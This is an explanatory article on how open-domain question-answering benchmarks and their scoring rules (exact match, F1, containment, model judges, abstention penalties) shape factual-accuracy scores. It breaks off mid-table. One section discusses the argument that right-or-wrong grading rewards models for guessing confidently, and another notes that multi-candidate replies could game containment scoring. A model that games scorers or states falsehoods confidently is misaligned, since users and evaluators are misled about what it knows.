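# Measuring factual accuracy with open-domain question-answering benchmarks: what TriviaQA, HotpotQA, ASQA and ELI5 test, and where their scores mislead

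## What goes into an open-domain question-answering score

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. One such question is what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for. Researchers have gathered many thousands of these questions into benchmarks. They put each question to a language model, compare the reply with an answer stored in the dataset, and report the average score, usually as a percentage.

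That percentage sometimes roughly matches the share of facts the model gets right, but it also depends on how people chose the questions, how complete the stored answers are, which documents the model could consult, and how strictly a program compared the model's answers with the stored ones. Anyone who runs such a test or judges a reported result therefore needs to know what they can conclude about a model's factual accuracy from a score on that particular question set.

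### The four parts of a benchmark

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during the Second World War. The dataset stores the answer "The Guns of Navarone".

That pair shows two parts of every such benchmark, the questions and the gold answers. Gold answers are the reference answers stored in the dataset, and they may have aliases, which are alternative wordings that also count as correct. A benchmark must also either provide a corpus, the documents a system may search before it answers, or allow no searching. The fourth part is a scorer, the rule or program that marks a reply against the gold answer. Changing any of these four parts can change the same model's score.

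A score depends partly on which questions are used, even within one benchmark. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained a version of Google's T5 language model with about 11 billion parameters to answer questions without consulting any documents. It scored 35.2 on NQ-open, a set of real Google queries, and 42.8 on WebQuestions, which also comes from web queries. On TriviaQA, it scored 51.9 on the development questions and 61.6 on the official test questions for Wikipedia. These two scores differ by nearly ten points, but either could be mistaken for "the TriviaQA result".

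A correct answer counts as wrong if the list of gold answers omits it. Roberts and colleagues found a question about where the United States launches space shuttles from whose only gold answer was "florida", so Cape Canaveral and the Kennedy Space Center both counted as wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) judged twelve systems' answers to 301 NQ-open questions by hand and added every answer they accepted to the gold lists. The score of DPR, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them, rose from 45.9 to 58.8 on the same answers.

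The scoring method can change the result even more. In the same experiment, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 12.6 when its replies had to use the reference answer's wording, 77.1 when it judged its own replies, and 71.4 when people judged them.

### From a supplied passage to a whole encyclopedia

The effect of the corpus is easiest to see in the field's history. Open-domain question answering grew out of reading comprehension, in which a system answers a question about a text supplied with it. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of 52 datasets, describes reading comprehension as a stepping stone to the open-domain task.

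To build *SQuAD*, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers wrote questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answers in it, which yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. A model taking the test receives the paragraph with each question, so it only has to locate the answer in that text.

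In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) introduced DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia for the answer instead of being given the paragraph that contains it. Its retriever selects five articles from the roughly five million in English Wikipedia by comparing the words and word pairs in the question with those in each article. Its reader, a neural network, then marks the answer in the retrieved text. The reader produced the exact answer to 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions when it was given the right paragraph, 49.4% when it was given only the right article, and 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. The full-Wikipedia test used a slightly simpler reader, because the omitted features had not helped in that setting.

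The retriever caused only part of the drop, since the answer appeared somewhere in the five articles for 77.8% of the questions. Chen and colleagues attribute a large part of the drop to the questions, which people wrote while looking at a specific paragraph. For example, "Which governing bodies have veto power?" makes very little sense without the paragraph on the European Union that went with it.

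For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write questions that require facts from two documents. Their baseline model scored 44.4 on the development questions in the "distractor" setting, where it received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed. It scored 24.7 on the same questions in the "full wiki" setting, where it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. A HotpotQA score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

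Even systems that search Wikipedia may use different versions of it. Chen and colleagues used whole articles from a December 2016 snapshot. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, used a December 2018 snapshot for their main experiments and cut it into about 13 million short blocks. If an answer changes over time, the snapshot's date determines which answer a system can find. The amount of text a system reads also matters. Lee and colleagues cite results for BERTserini, which scored 19.1 on SQuAD questions when it read five articles and 36.6 when it read 29 separate paragraphs.

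### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model answers without a corpus, using only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its trained weights. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains retrieved documents, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Roberts and colleagues took the terms "closed-book" and "open-book" from school exams.

Lee and colleagues call the source of evidence "a modeling choice rather than a part of the task definition", and papers often list closed-book and open-book results in one column. Roberts and colleagues, for example, list their closed-book score of 35.2 on NQ-open beside an open-book score of 41.5 for DPR. This is a fair comparison of two ways to answer questions, but a poor measure of which model has stored more facts, because DPR can retrieve text from an encyclopedia.

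Closed-book scores tend to rise with model size. On TriviaQA's development questions, T5 scored 23.8 with 220 million parameters and 42.3 with 11 billion. Giving the model documents usually raises scores a good deal further. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) trained a mid-sized T5 to write paragraph-long answers to questions that have several defensible short answers, and measured the share of those short answers that appeared in the text. It was 10.3% closed-book, 41.0% with five retrieved passages, and 88.7% when the input held the annotators' own material, which included the short answers themselves.

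*NanoKnow* (2026) compares several sizes of a language model called nanochat. Closed-book accuracy again rose with size, and every version improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain shrank on average as the models grew. The models did better on SQuAD questions with the paragraph the question writer had worked from than with a passage from their own training data that also contained the answer.

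A closed-book score is evidence of what a model can recall, while an open-book score is evidence of how well a corpus, a retriever and a model work together. Separating their contributions requires further tests, because the model may have been able to answer correctly without any documents.

### Normalisation, exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L

Nearly all short-answer benchmarks use two measures that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD. For both, the scorer first normalises the model's answer and the gold answer by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. N(s) denotes the normalised form of a string s, a denotes the model's answer, and G denotes the set of gold answers to the question, including aliases.

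Exact match (EM) gives full marks or none:

$$\text{EM}(a, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) = N(g) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Treat each normalised string as a bag of words, in which order does not matter but repeats count. Let c be the number of words the two bags have in common, and let |a| and |g| be the number of words in the answer and in the gold answer. Then

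$$P = \frac{c}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|g|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the gold answer. Recall, R, is the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced. If the two answers share no words, F1 is 0. If a question has several gold answers, the scorer keeps the highest F1. The benchmark's EM and F1 scores are averages over all questions.

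Suppose a model answers the question about the Dodecanese Campaign with "Guns of Navarone film". After normalisation the gold answer is "guns of navarone", three words, and the reply is "guns of navarone film", four words. The strings differ, so EM is 0. Three words overlap, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3 = 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} \approx 0.86$$

If the model had left out "film", it would have scored 1 on both measures, because normalisation removes "The" from the reference answer. If it had named the wrong film, *Force 10 from Navarone*, EM would still be 0, while F1 would be 0.29 for the one shared word. EM thus gives the same score to a harmless extra word and a factual error. F1 scores the error lower, but still gives it partial credit.

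People do not reach 100 on these measures either. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowd worker's SQuAD answers against other workers' answers and obtained an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches arose because one answer included inessential words, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough".

For answers of a sentence or more, exact match is useless, and researchers commonly turn to ROUGE-L, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. It replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, LCS: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For an answer a and a reference r,

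$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, r)}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, r)}{|r|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference is "jellyfish have nerves but no brains" and the model's answer is "jellyfish have brains but no nerves", the longest common subsequence is "jellyfish have but no", so precision and recall are both 4/6 and ROUGE-L is 0.67. Token F1 for the same false answer is a perfect 1, since the two texts contain the same six words. ROUGE-L is lower here because it depends on word order, but neither metric measures meaning.

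### NQ-open and its relatives

NQ-open supplies the questions for two of the later sets. It comes from Natural Questions, a collection of anonymised Google Search queries for which annotators looked for answers in a Wikipedia page that the search had returned. Lee and colleagues made the open version by keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (roughly, words) and discarding the page. They dropped longer answers because these often resembled extracts from a page. This left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. Google keeps the official Natural Questions test set private, so the 3,610 test questions come from the original, public development set.

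Most people who typed the queries in NQ-open did not know the answers, whereas a quiz writer does. That makes NQ-open closer to ordinary use than TriviaQA, but messier. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) report in *AMBIGQA* that annotators of NQ-open's test questions agreed only 49.2% of the time by string match, in large part because many of the queries are ambiguous. A model with an exact-match score of 50 on NQ-open could therefore be right much more than half the time.

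Min and colleagues had annotators look for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-open questions. ASQA takes the ambiguous questions from this set and adds paragraph-long answers. Two other datasets also go beyond a single short answer. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) contains generated questions that each have at least five correct answers, such as which players a basketball team has drafted. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collects requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

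| Set | Source of questions | Size (test questions) | Typical answer | References per question | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | 95,956; unfiltered 110,495 (11,313) | 2.0 words | 1, plus Wikipedia aliases | EM, token F1 |
| NQ-open | Google queries | 91,535 (3,610) | 2.2 words | 1.8 on average | EM |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers shown two Wikipedia paragraphs | 112,779 (7,405 per setting) | 2.2 words | 1 | EM, token F1 |
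| AmbigQA | NQ-open | 14,042 (2,004) | 2.4 words for each reading | 2.8 on average, one per reading | F1 over the set of answers |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions in AmbigQA | 6,316 (1,015) | 64.8 words | 2; 1 in training data | ROUGE-L and a check for each short answer |
| QAMPARI | Wikidata and Wikipedia tables | 63,911 (1,000) | List of 13 entities on average, median 7 | 1 list | F1 over the list |
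| ELI5 | Reddit | 272,000 (25,000) | 130.6 words | 1, the top-voted reply | ROUGE |

Some of these figures depend on the source. Stelmakh and colleagues report 103.0 words for ELI5 answers and 2.8 answers per AmbigQA question, both from development data, while Min and colleagues report 2.1 distinct answers per question. The TriviaQA test size is for the split that Lee and colleagues made from the unfiltered questions.

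F1 also has two meanings in the last column. It is calculated over the words in a single answer for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but over whole answers in a set for AmbigQA and QAMPARI. In the second case, a model that names half the right players and nobody else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

The number in brackets matters more than the total for interpreting scores, since most of the total is training data. With 3,610 questions and an accuracy near 50%, random variation in the choice of questions alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. With the 301 questions that Kamalloo and colleagues judged by hand, the margin is 5.6 points. The seven sets are also not independent measurements. A model that has memorised the answers to NQ-open's questions also has an advantage on AmbigQA and ASQA, so similar results on all three are weaker confirmation than they look.

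## Single-answer questions: what TriviaQA measures

Questions with one short answer are the simplest to ask and score, and researchers have used TriviaQA's questions to test factual recall since 2017. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 500 of them to compare modified and unmodified language models. But TriviaQA is now of little use for comparing strong models, largely because of the kind of question it contains.

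### From quiz websites to a dataset

Joshi and colleagues started with the questions and looked for documents afterwards. They removed quiz-site questions of fewer than four words, which were mostly too simple or too vague. They then entered each remaining question into Bing, leaving out the answer to avoid biasing the results. They excluded the quiz sites themselves and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, then downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also added the Wikipedia articles on people, places and things mentioned in each question.

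Finally, they threw out every document that did not contain the answer as a text string, and every question left without a document. This removed about 13% of the pairs, reducing them from 110,495 to 95,956. The filter favours questions whose answers are easy to find in the expected wording with a web search. Open-domain tests normally use the unfiltered release, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the filtered questions.

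Most answers in both versions are well-known names. In a sample of 200 pairs, Joshi and colleagues found that 92.85% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles and only 4.17% were numbers. About a third of the titles were people and a quarter were places. The 95,956 filtered questions share only 40,478 different answers.

TriviaQA questions contain many clues. They average 14 words, and 73.5% of the sampled questions named a narrow category for the answer, such as "fragrant essential oil". One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Anyone who knows that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City can answer without the other clues. A high TriviaQA score is therefore good evidence that a model can identify a famous name from a description, but much weaker evidence about its knowledge of dates, quantities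 or obscure people.

TriviaQA's often-quoted "human performance" of 80% mostly reflects how often the supplied documents contained the facts needed to answer. Joshi and colleagues gave an annotator the documents for 986 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 1,345 with web evidence. The annotator had to answer if the documents contained the necessary facts and abstain if they did not. The annotator answered 79.6% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.3% of the web questions correctly, while the documents were sufficient for 79.7% and 75.4%, so the annotator got almost every answerable question right. Because the test didn't measure people's memory, a model's score of 85% from memory doesn't show that it knows more trivia than people.

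### Test questions that also appear in the training data

Many early systems were trained on TriviaQA's training questions before being scored on its test questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined how much the two sets overlap. The random split had left no exact duplicates between them, but it did not remove paraphrases.

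Lewis and colleagues checked automatically for answers shared between the training and test sets by normalising all the gold answers and aliases and looking for matches. At least one accepted answer also belonged to a training question for 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions and 63.6% of NQ-open's. Some of the difference is due to TriviaQA's long alias lists, which average 13.7 accepted answers per question.

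Identifying shared questions required human judgement. For each of 1,000 test questions, the annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a paraphrase for 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample and 32.5% of the NQ-open sample. Lewis and colleagues then inspected 100 of the overlapping pairs, and 81 differed by only one or two words. Some paraphrases are harder to recognise. For example, one TriviaQA question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, and its training counterpart asks which island with a monastery shares its name with a folk-rock band.

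The effect on exact-match scores was large:

| System | All TriviaQA test questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Answer not in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads 100 retrieved passages) | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 57.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies an answer) | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

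The nearest-neighbour system finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It has no knowledge beyond the training set, yet it outscored BART, a neural language model. If a third of all test questions have a paraphrase in the training set, BART earned roughly 23 of its 26.7 points on those questions.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap between the columns. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to fall in the last group. The questions in that group are therefore probably harder for any system, whatever its training data.

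The study applies less directly to today's models. Developers usually test a general model after showing it a handful of example questions at most, so TriviaQA's training set no longer gives it the same direct help. But the quiz sites and the dataset are public, so a model trained on the web may have read the test questions with their answers. These could include questions with no paraphrase in the training set, so testing only on the "clean" questions offers little protection. The 2020 figures indicate how much a near-duplicate can help, but not how many a particular web-trained model has seen.

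Memorisation makes a closed-book score misleading only if the model remembers the quiz question and could not answer the same question in other words. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for fabricated answers, generates new questions from Wikipedia at each evaluation. This makes leakage less likely, but the test changes slightly from one run to the next.

### Why developers moved to harder questions

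The scores in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, show that TriviaQA now does little to distinguish strong models. These scores are for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants.

| Base model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 83.3 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 82.8 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
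| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 85.6 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

The three models' scores span 2.8 points on TriviaQA, 26.9 on SimpleQA Verified and 35.5 on FACTS Parametric. V3.2 scores slightly higher than V4-Flash on TriviaQA but lower on the other two. DeepSeek left out TriviaQA and FACTS Parametric when it compared its next base model with these three in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It kept SimpleQA Verified, on which the new model scored 42.3.

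TriviaQA is more informative than SimpleQA for small models, because their SimpleQA scores are nearly all close to zero. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored between 52% and 75% on TriviaQA and between 2% and 6% on SimpleQA. In the same experiments, however, 100 steps of further training raised the TriviaQA scores by 3.6 to 12.7 points. The models probably learned few new facts in such a short run, so a TriviaQA score seems to depend partly on how readily a model produces facts it has already learned.

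#### SimpleQA

OpenAI researchers introduced SimpleQA in 2024 because they considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models. Paid annotators wrote its 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, so annotators asked "which city" or "what year" rather than "where" or "when". A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and numbers 15.3%, a very different mix from TriviaQA's.

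To keep the benchmark difficult, the annotator saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two disagreed. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues traced 2.8% of these answers to real faults in the data and estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. One faulty question was about the year in which a fair exhibited John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the fair exhibited it in both 2014 and 2015.

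SimpleQA's annotators collected questions that models like GPT-4o tend to miss. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of them correctly, which therefore does not imply that it gets most factual questions wrong in ordinary use.

#### SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They first reduced repetition. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, for example, probably because individual annotators had found an easy way to produce similar questions. Allowing each source page only once and removing near-duplicates left 2,664 questions. They removed another 809 because the source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content, a reason unrelated to question quality. Balancing topics and answer types reduced the set to 1,218.

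They then checked the gold answers against the cited pages and against models with web search. They corrected some answers and removed 145 of the remaining questions (12%) because their sources conflicted or their wording was ambiguous. That share is far above the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The selection process may explain part of the difference. At several stages, Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models can be marked wrong because the gold answer is wrong.

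Other corrections concerned precision. Some gold dates were more or less specific than the question required, and under the original grading instructions numbers had to match to the last significant figure. The new set gives an acceptable range for most numerical answers. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, which was 8,282, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is now accepted, so 8,333 is marked correct where it was previously marked wrong. These ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

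Finally, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. This kind of filtering can disadvantage the models used for it. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while most other models' scores changed by less than 2 points.

#### FACTS Parametric

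The questions in FACTS Parametric come from topics that many users ask about, and some look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) chose the least common of the eligible topics and required every answer to have support in Wikipedia, assuming that all large models have trained on it. If a model fails a question, it is therefore more likely to have been trained on the answer and failed to recall it.

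Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, produced the provisional answers. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried the questions from memory, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer. The final set has 2,104 questions, half of them kept private to make training on them harder. Because the five models got every question wrong during filtering, they would score near zero on the set, which makes it a poor basis for comparing them with proprietary models.

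#### Where the scores stand

In 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on SimpleQA Verified, with 55.3% correct, ahead of GPT-5 with 50.9%. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues measured 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The 13-point gain between the two Gemini generations suggests that FACTS Parametric, too, may not stay hard for long.

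DeepSeek's 2026 score of 55.2 for V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified is not directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's similar score, because the tests differed. DeepSeek showed its base model 25 example questions and lists exact match as the metric, whereas Haas and colleagues gave no examples and had a language model judge the answers. Access to search makes a far bigger difference. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores with tools enabled, so a result above 90 is a reason to check whether the model could search the web.

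### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Under plain accuracy, a false answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Model B gets 75 right and 5 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. Model A scores five points higher.

Yet A and B may have exactly the same knowledge. If B had guessed at its 20 unanswered questions and got a quarter of them right, it would have added 5 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, matching A's result. Whether those guesses are an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

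SimpleQA's grading keeps the two kinds of failure apart. A model judge marks a reply as correct if it contains the gold answer and nothing that contradicts it, as incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer, even tentatively, and otherwise as not attempted. With c, i and n for the number of replies in these three classes, Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that the model got right, c/(c + i + n), and the share of attempted questions that it got right, c/(c + i). They combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean:

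$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

An alternative is to subtract a penalty of p points for each wrong answer. The choice of measure decides which model wins:

| Measure, for 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 80 | 75 |
| Correct, given attempted | 80 | 93.8 |
| F-score | 80 | 83.3 |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 1 | 60 | 70 |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 9 | −100 | 30 |

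B comes out ahead as soon as a wrong answer costs more than a third of a point.

The F-score still leaves room for guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model can raise it by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the actual threshold is often lower. Let q be the chance that a guess is right, and let c, i and n be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers on all the other questions. Guessing gives an expected score of (2c + 2q)/(2c + 2i + n + 2), and abstaining gives 2c/(2c + 2i + n + 1). Guessing gives the higher expected score whenever q is more than half the score from abstaining. A model with an F-score of 56 therefore gains from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. Only a fixed penalty for wrong answers gives a threshold that doesn't depend on the model's own score.

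Models differ enough in how often they decline to answer that the choice of scoring rule can change their ranking. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o scores higher on accuracy and narrowly higher on F-score. With a penalty of one point per error, Claude scores higher, at −7.2 points per 100 questions against −22.6. The ranking of two OpenAI models on FACTS Parametric also depends on the metric. o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy by 57.0 to 55.7, but GPT-5, which declined 13.3% of the questions to o3's 1.9%, had the better F-score, 59.7 against 57.6.

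Telling every model to guess can also remove the difference. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction to each question that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test," according to the methodology notes in its *SimpleQA Verified*. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested. Epoch AI now reports plain accuracy and has retired its older scores, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The new method measures what models can recall more cleanly, but it doesn't show whether they would admit to not knowing.

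### Does right-or-wrong grading cause hallucination?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the right-or-wrong grading used in benchmarks of this kind mismeasures models and also helps to keep them producing plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model trained on entirely correct text would make some factual errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They blame grading only for the survival of these errors through later training, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, any guess with some chance of being right has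 a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

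This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 points at 0.9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Epoch AI's instruction to guess is close to the wording Kalai and colleagues suggest for that case. They object mainly to tests that reward guessing without telling the model so.

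*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the argument and adds that training can reward long, confident replies regardless of their accuracy. The mathematics about test scores is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less secure because it assumes that developers train models to maximise these scores, and Kalai and colleagues do not test what happens to a model when the grading changes. Epoch AI's figures suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. Models competing on the same leaderboards declined to answer between 2% and 82% of the same questions, so some developers evidently do not follow the incentive to guess.

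Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. A model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data therefore gives a wrong answer but does not hallucinate. On this definition, the number of incorrect answers on SimpleQA is not a hallucination rate, and teaching a model to abstain can reduce its hallucinations without adding to its knowledge.

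Confidence thresholds also work only if models can judge how likely they are to be right. Wei and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence along with their SimpleQA answers. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so a model told to answer only when more than 75% confident would often answer when its actual chance of being right was lower than that.

The trade-off between giving more facts and being accurate also appears without fixed questions. BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions* (2026), asks models to write down what they know about 10,000 subjects and compares their statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. When prompted for more facts per subject, GPT-5.4 produced a larger share of the reference facts (27.4%, up from 20.7%), but a smaller share of its statements were correct (71–73%, down from 77.7%).

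## Scoring short answers: exact match, containment and model judges

A program scores a short answer by finding it in the model's reply, normalising it and deciding whether it matches a gold answer. A mistake at any step can look like a gap in the model's knowledge, and usually only a check by hand shows how often that happens.

### Extracting the answer

Early question-answering systems output only a short phrase. Current models often reason at length before answering, so the scorer needs a rule for picking out the final answer, such as taking whatever follows "the answer is".

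Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared five such rules on open reasoning models, mainly using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version under the strictest rule, but lower under a rule that recognised more phrasings. Another rule took the last standalone capital letter as the answer, and in one reply that letter was a "C" used as a unit of measurement. In 2.8% to 6.8% of replies, the model was still reasoning when it reached the length limit, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself.

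On TriviaQA, Jo and colleagues also fed each model's reasoning back to it, followed by the word "Answer:", to get a short final answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 42.7 with rule-based extraction to 55.3. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B rose from 35.6 to 55.8, moving from fourth of five models to first. Better extraction may not explain the whole gain, since a model can write a different answer the second time. Still, with differences this large, replies without an extractable answer are worth counting separately from wrong answers.

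### Normalising the answer

The standard normalisation causes some equivalent answers not to match, because it changes either too much or too little. It deletes hyphens, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and doesn't match "s block", a mismatch that Kamalloo and colleagues found in NQ-open. It leaves accents and number words unchanged, so "Beyonce" doesn't match "Beyoncé" and "one" doesn't match "1".

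Removing punctuation and articles also makes some different answers identical. "1.5 million" becomes "15 million" when it loses its decimal point, and "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the "A" is treated as an article. False matches between numbers matter most in question sets with many numerical answers.

### Matching the answer to the gold answer

Exact match and token F1 both penalise extra words, which makes them a poor fit for models that answer in sentences. Containment avoids this by counting a reply as correct if a gold answer appears anywhere in it:

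$$\text{Contain}(a, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(g) \text{ occurs within } N(a) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model judge instead reads the question, the gold answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers agree. The table gives an example of each kind of error for each of the four methods. The wrong answers in the first three rows are invented, and the other examples come from published tests.

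| Method | Correct answer it rejects | Wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "B. R. Ambedkar" (gold: "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar") | "15 million" (gold: "1.5 million") |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | "Jicheng" as an earlier name for Beijing (gold: "Peking") | "8 September 2011" (gold: "8 September 2010") |
| Containment | "September 8, 2010" (gold: "8 September 2010") | "Nanking, not Peking" (gold: "Peking") |
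| Model judge | "P-A-D-A-W-A-N" (gold: "Padawan") | "Bidhan Chandra Roy" as West Bengal's first chief minister (gold: "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh") |

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, compared containment with human verdicts on answers from four chatbots and language models. Containment matched the human verdict on 80% to 85% of the Natural Questions answers and 90% to 92% of the TriviaQA answers. Most of the disagreements were correct answers that containment had rejected. On TriviaQA, it also ranked the systems in the same order as people did.

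Developers had no reason to make those systems exploit the containment rule. But a model that names five candidates in every reply has five chances to include the gold answer, and containment does not penalise the wrong ones. Containment is therefore safest for comparing models whose replies are of similar length.

### What people accepted on NQ-open

Kamalloo and colleagues marked twelve systems' answers to 301 NQ-open questions by hand in 2023, when general language models were starting to compete with systems trained to give short answers. The answers made up 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers marked every pair. They could use a search engine, but didn't know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a gold answer. A third researcher settled the 13.6% of cases on which they disagreed.

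The table shows five of the twelve systems. EMDR², FiD-KD and DPR retrieved passages from Wikipedia, while InstructGPT answered without retrieval, with either no examples in its prompt or 64 example questions and answers. BEM is a small language model trained to recognise equivalent answers.

| System | EM | Token F1 | BEM as judge | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
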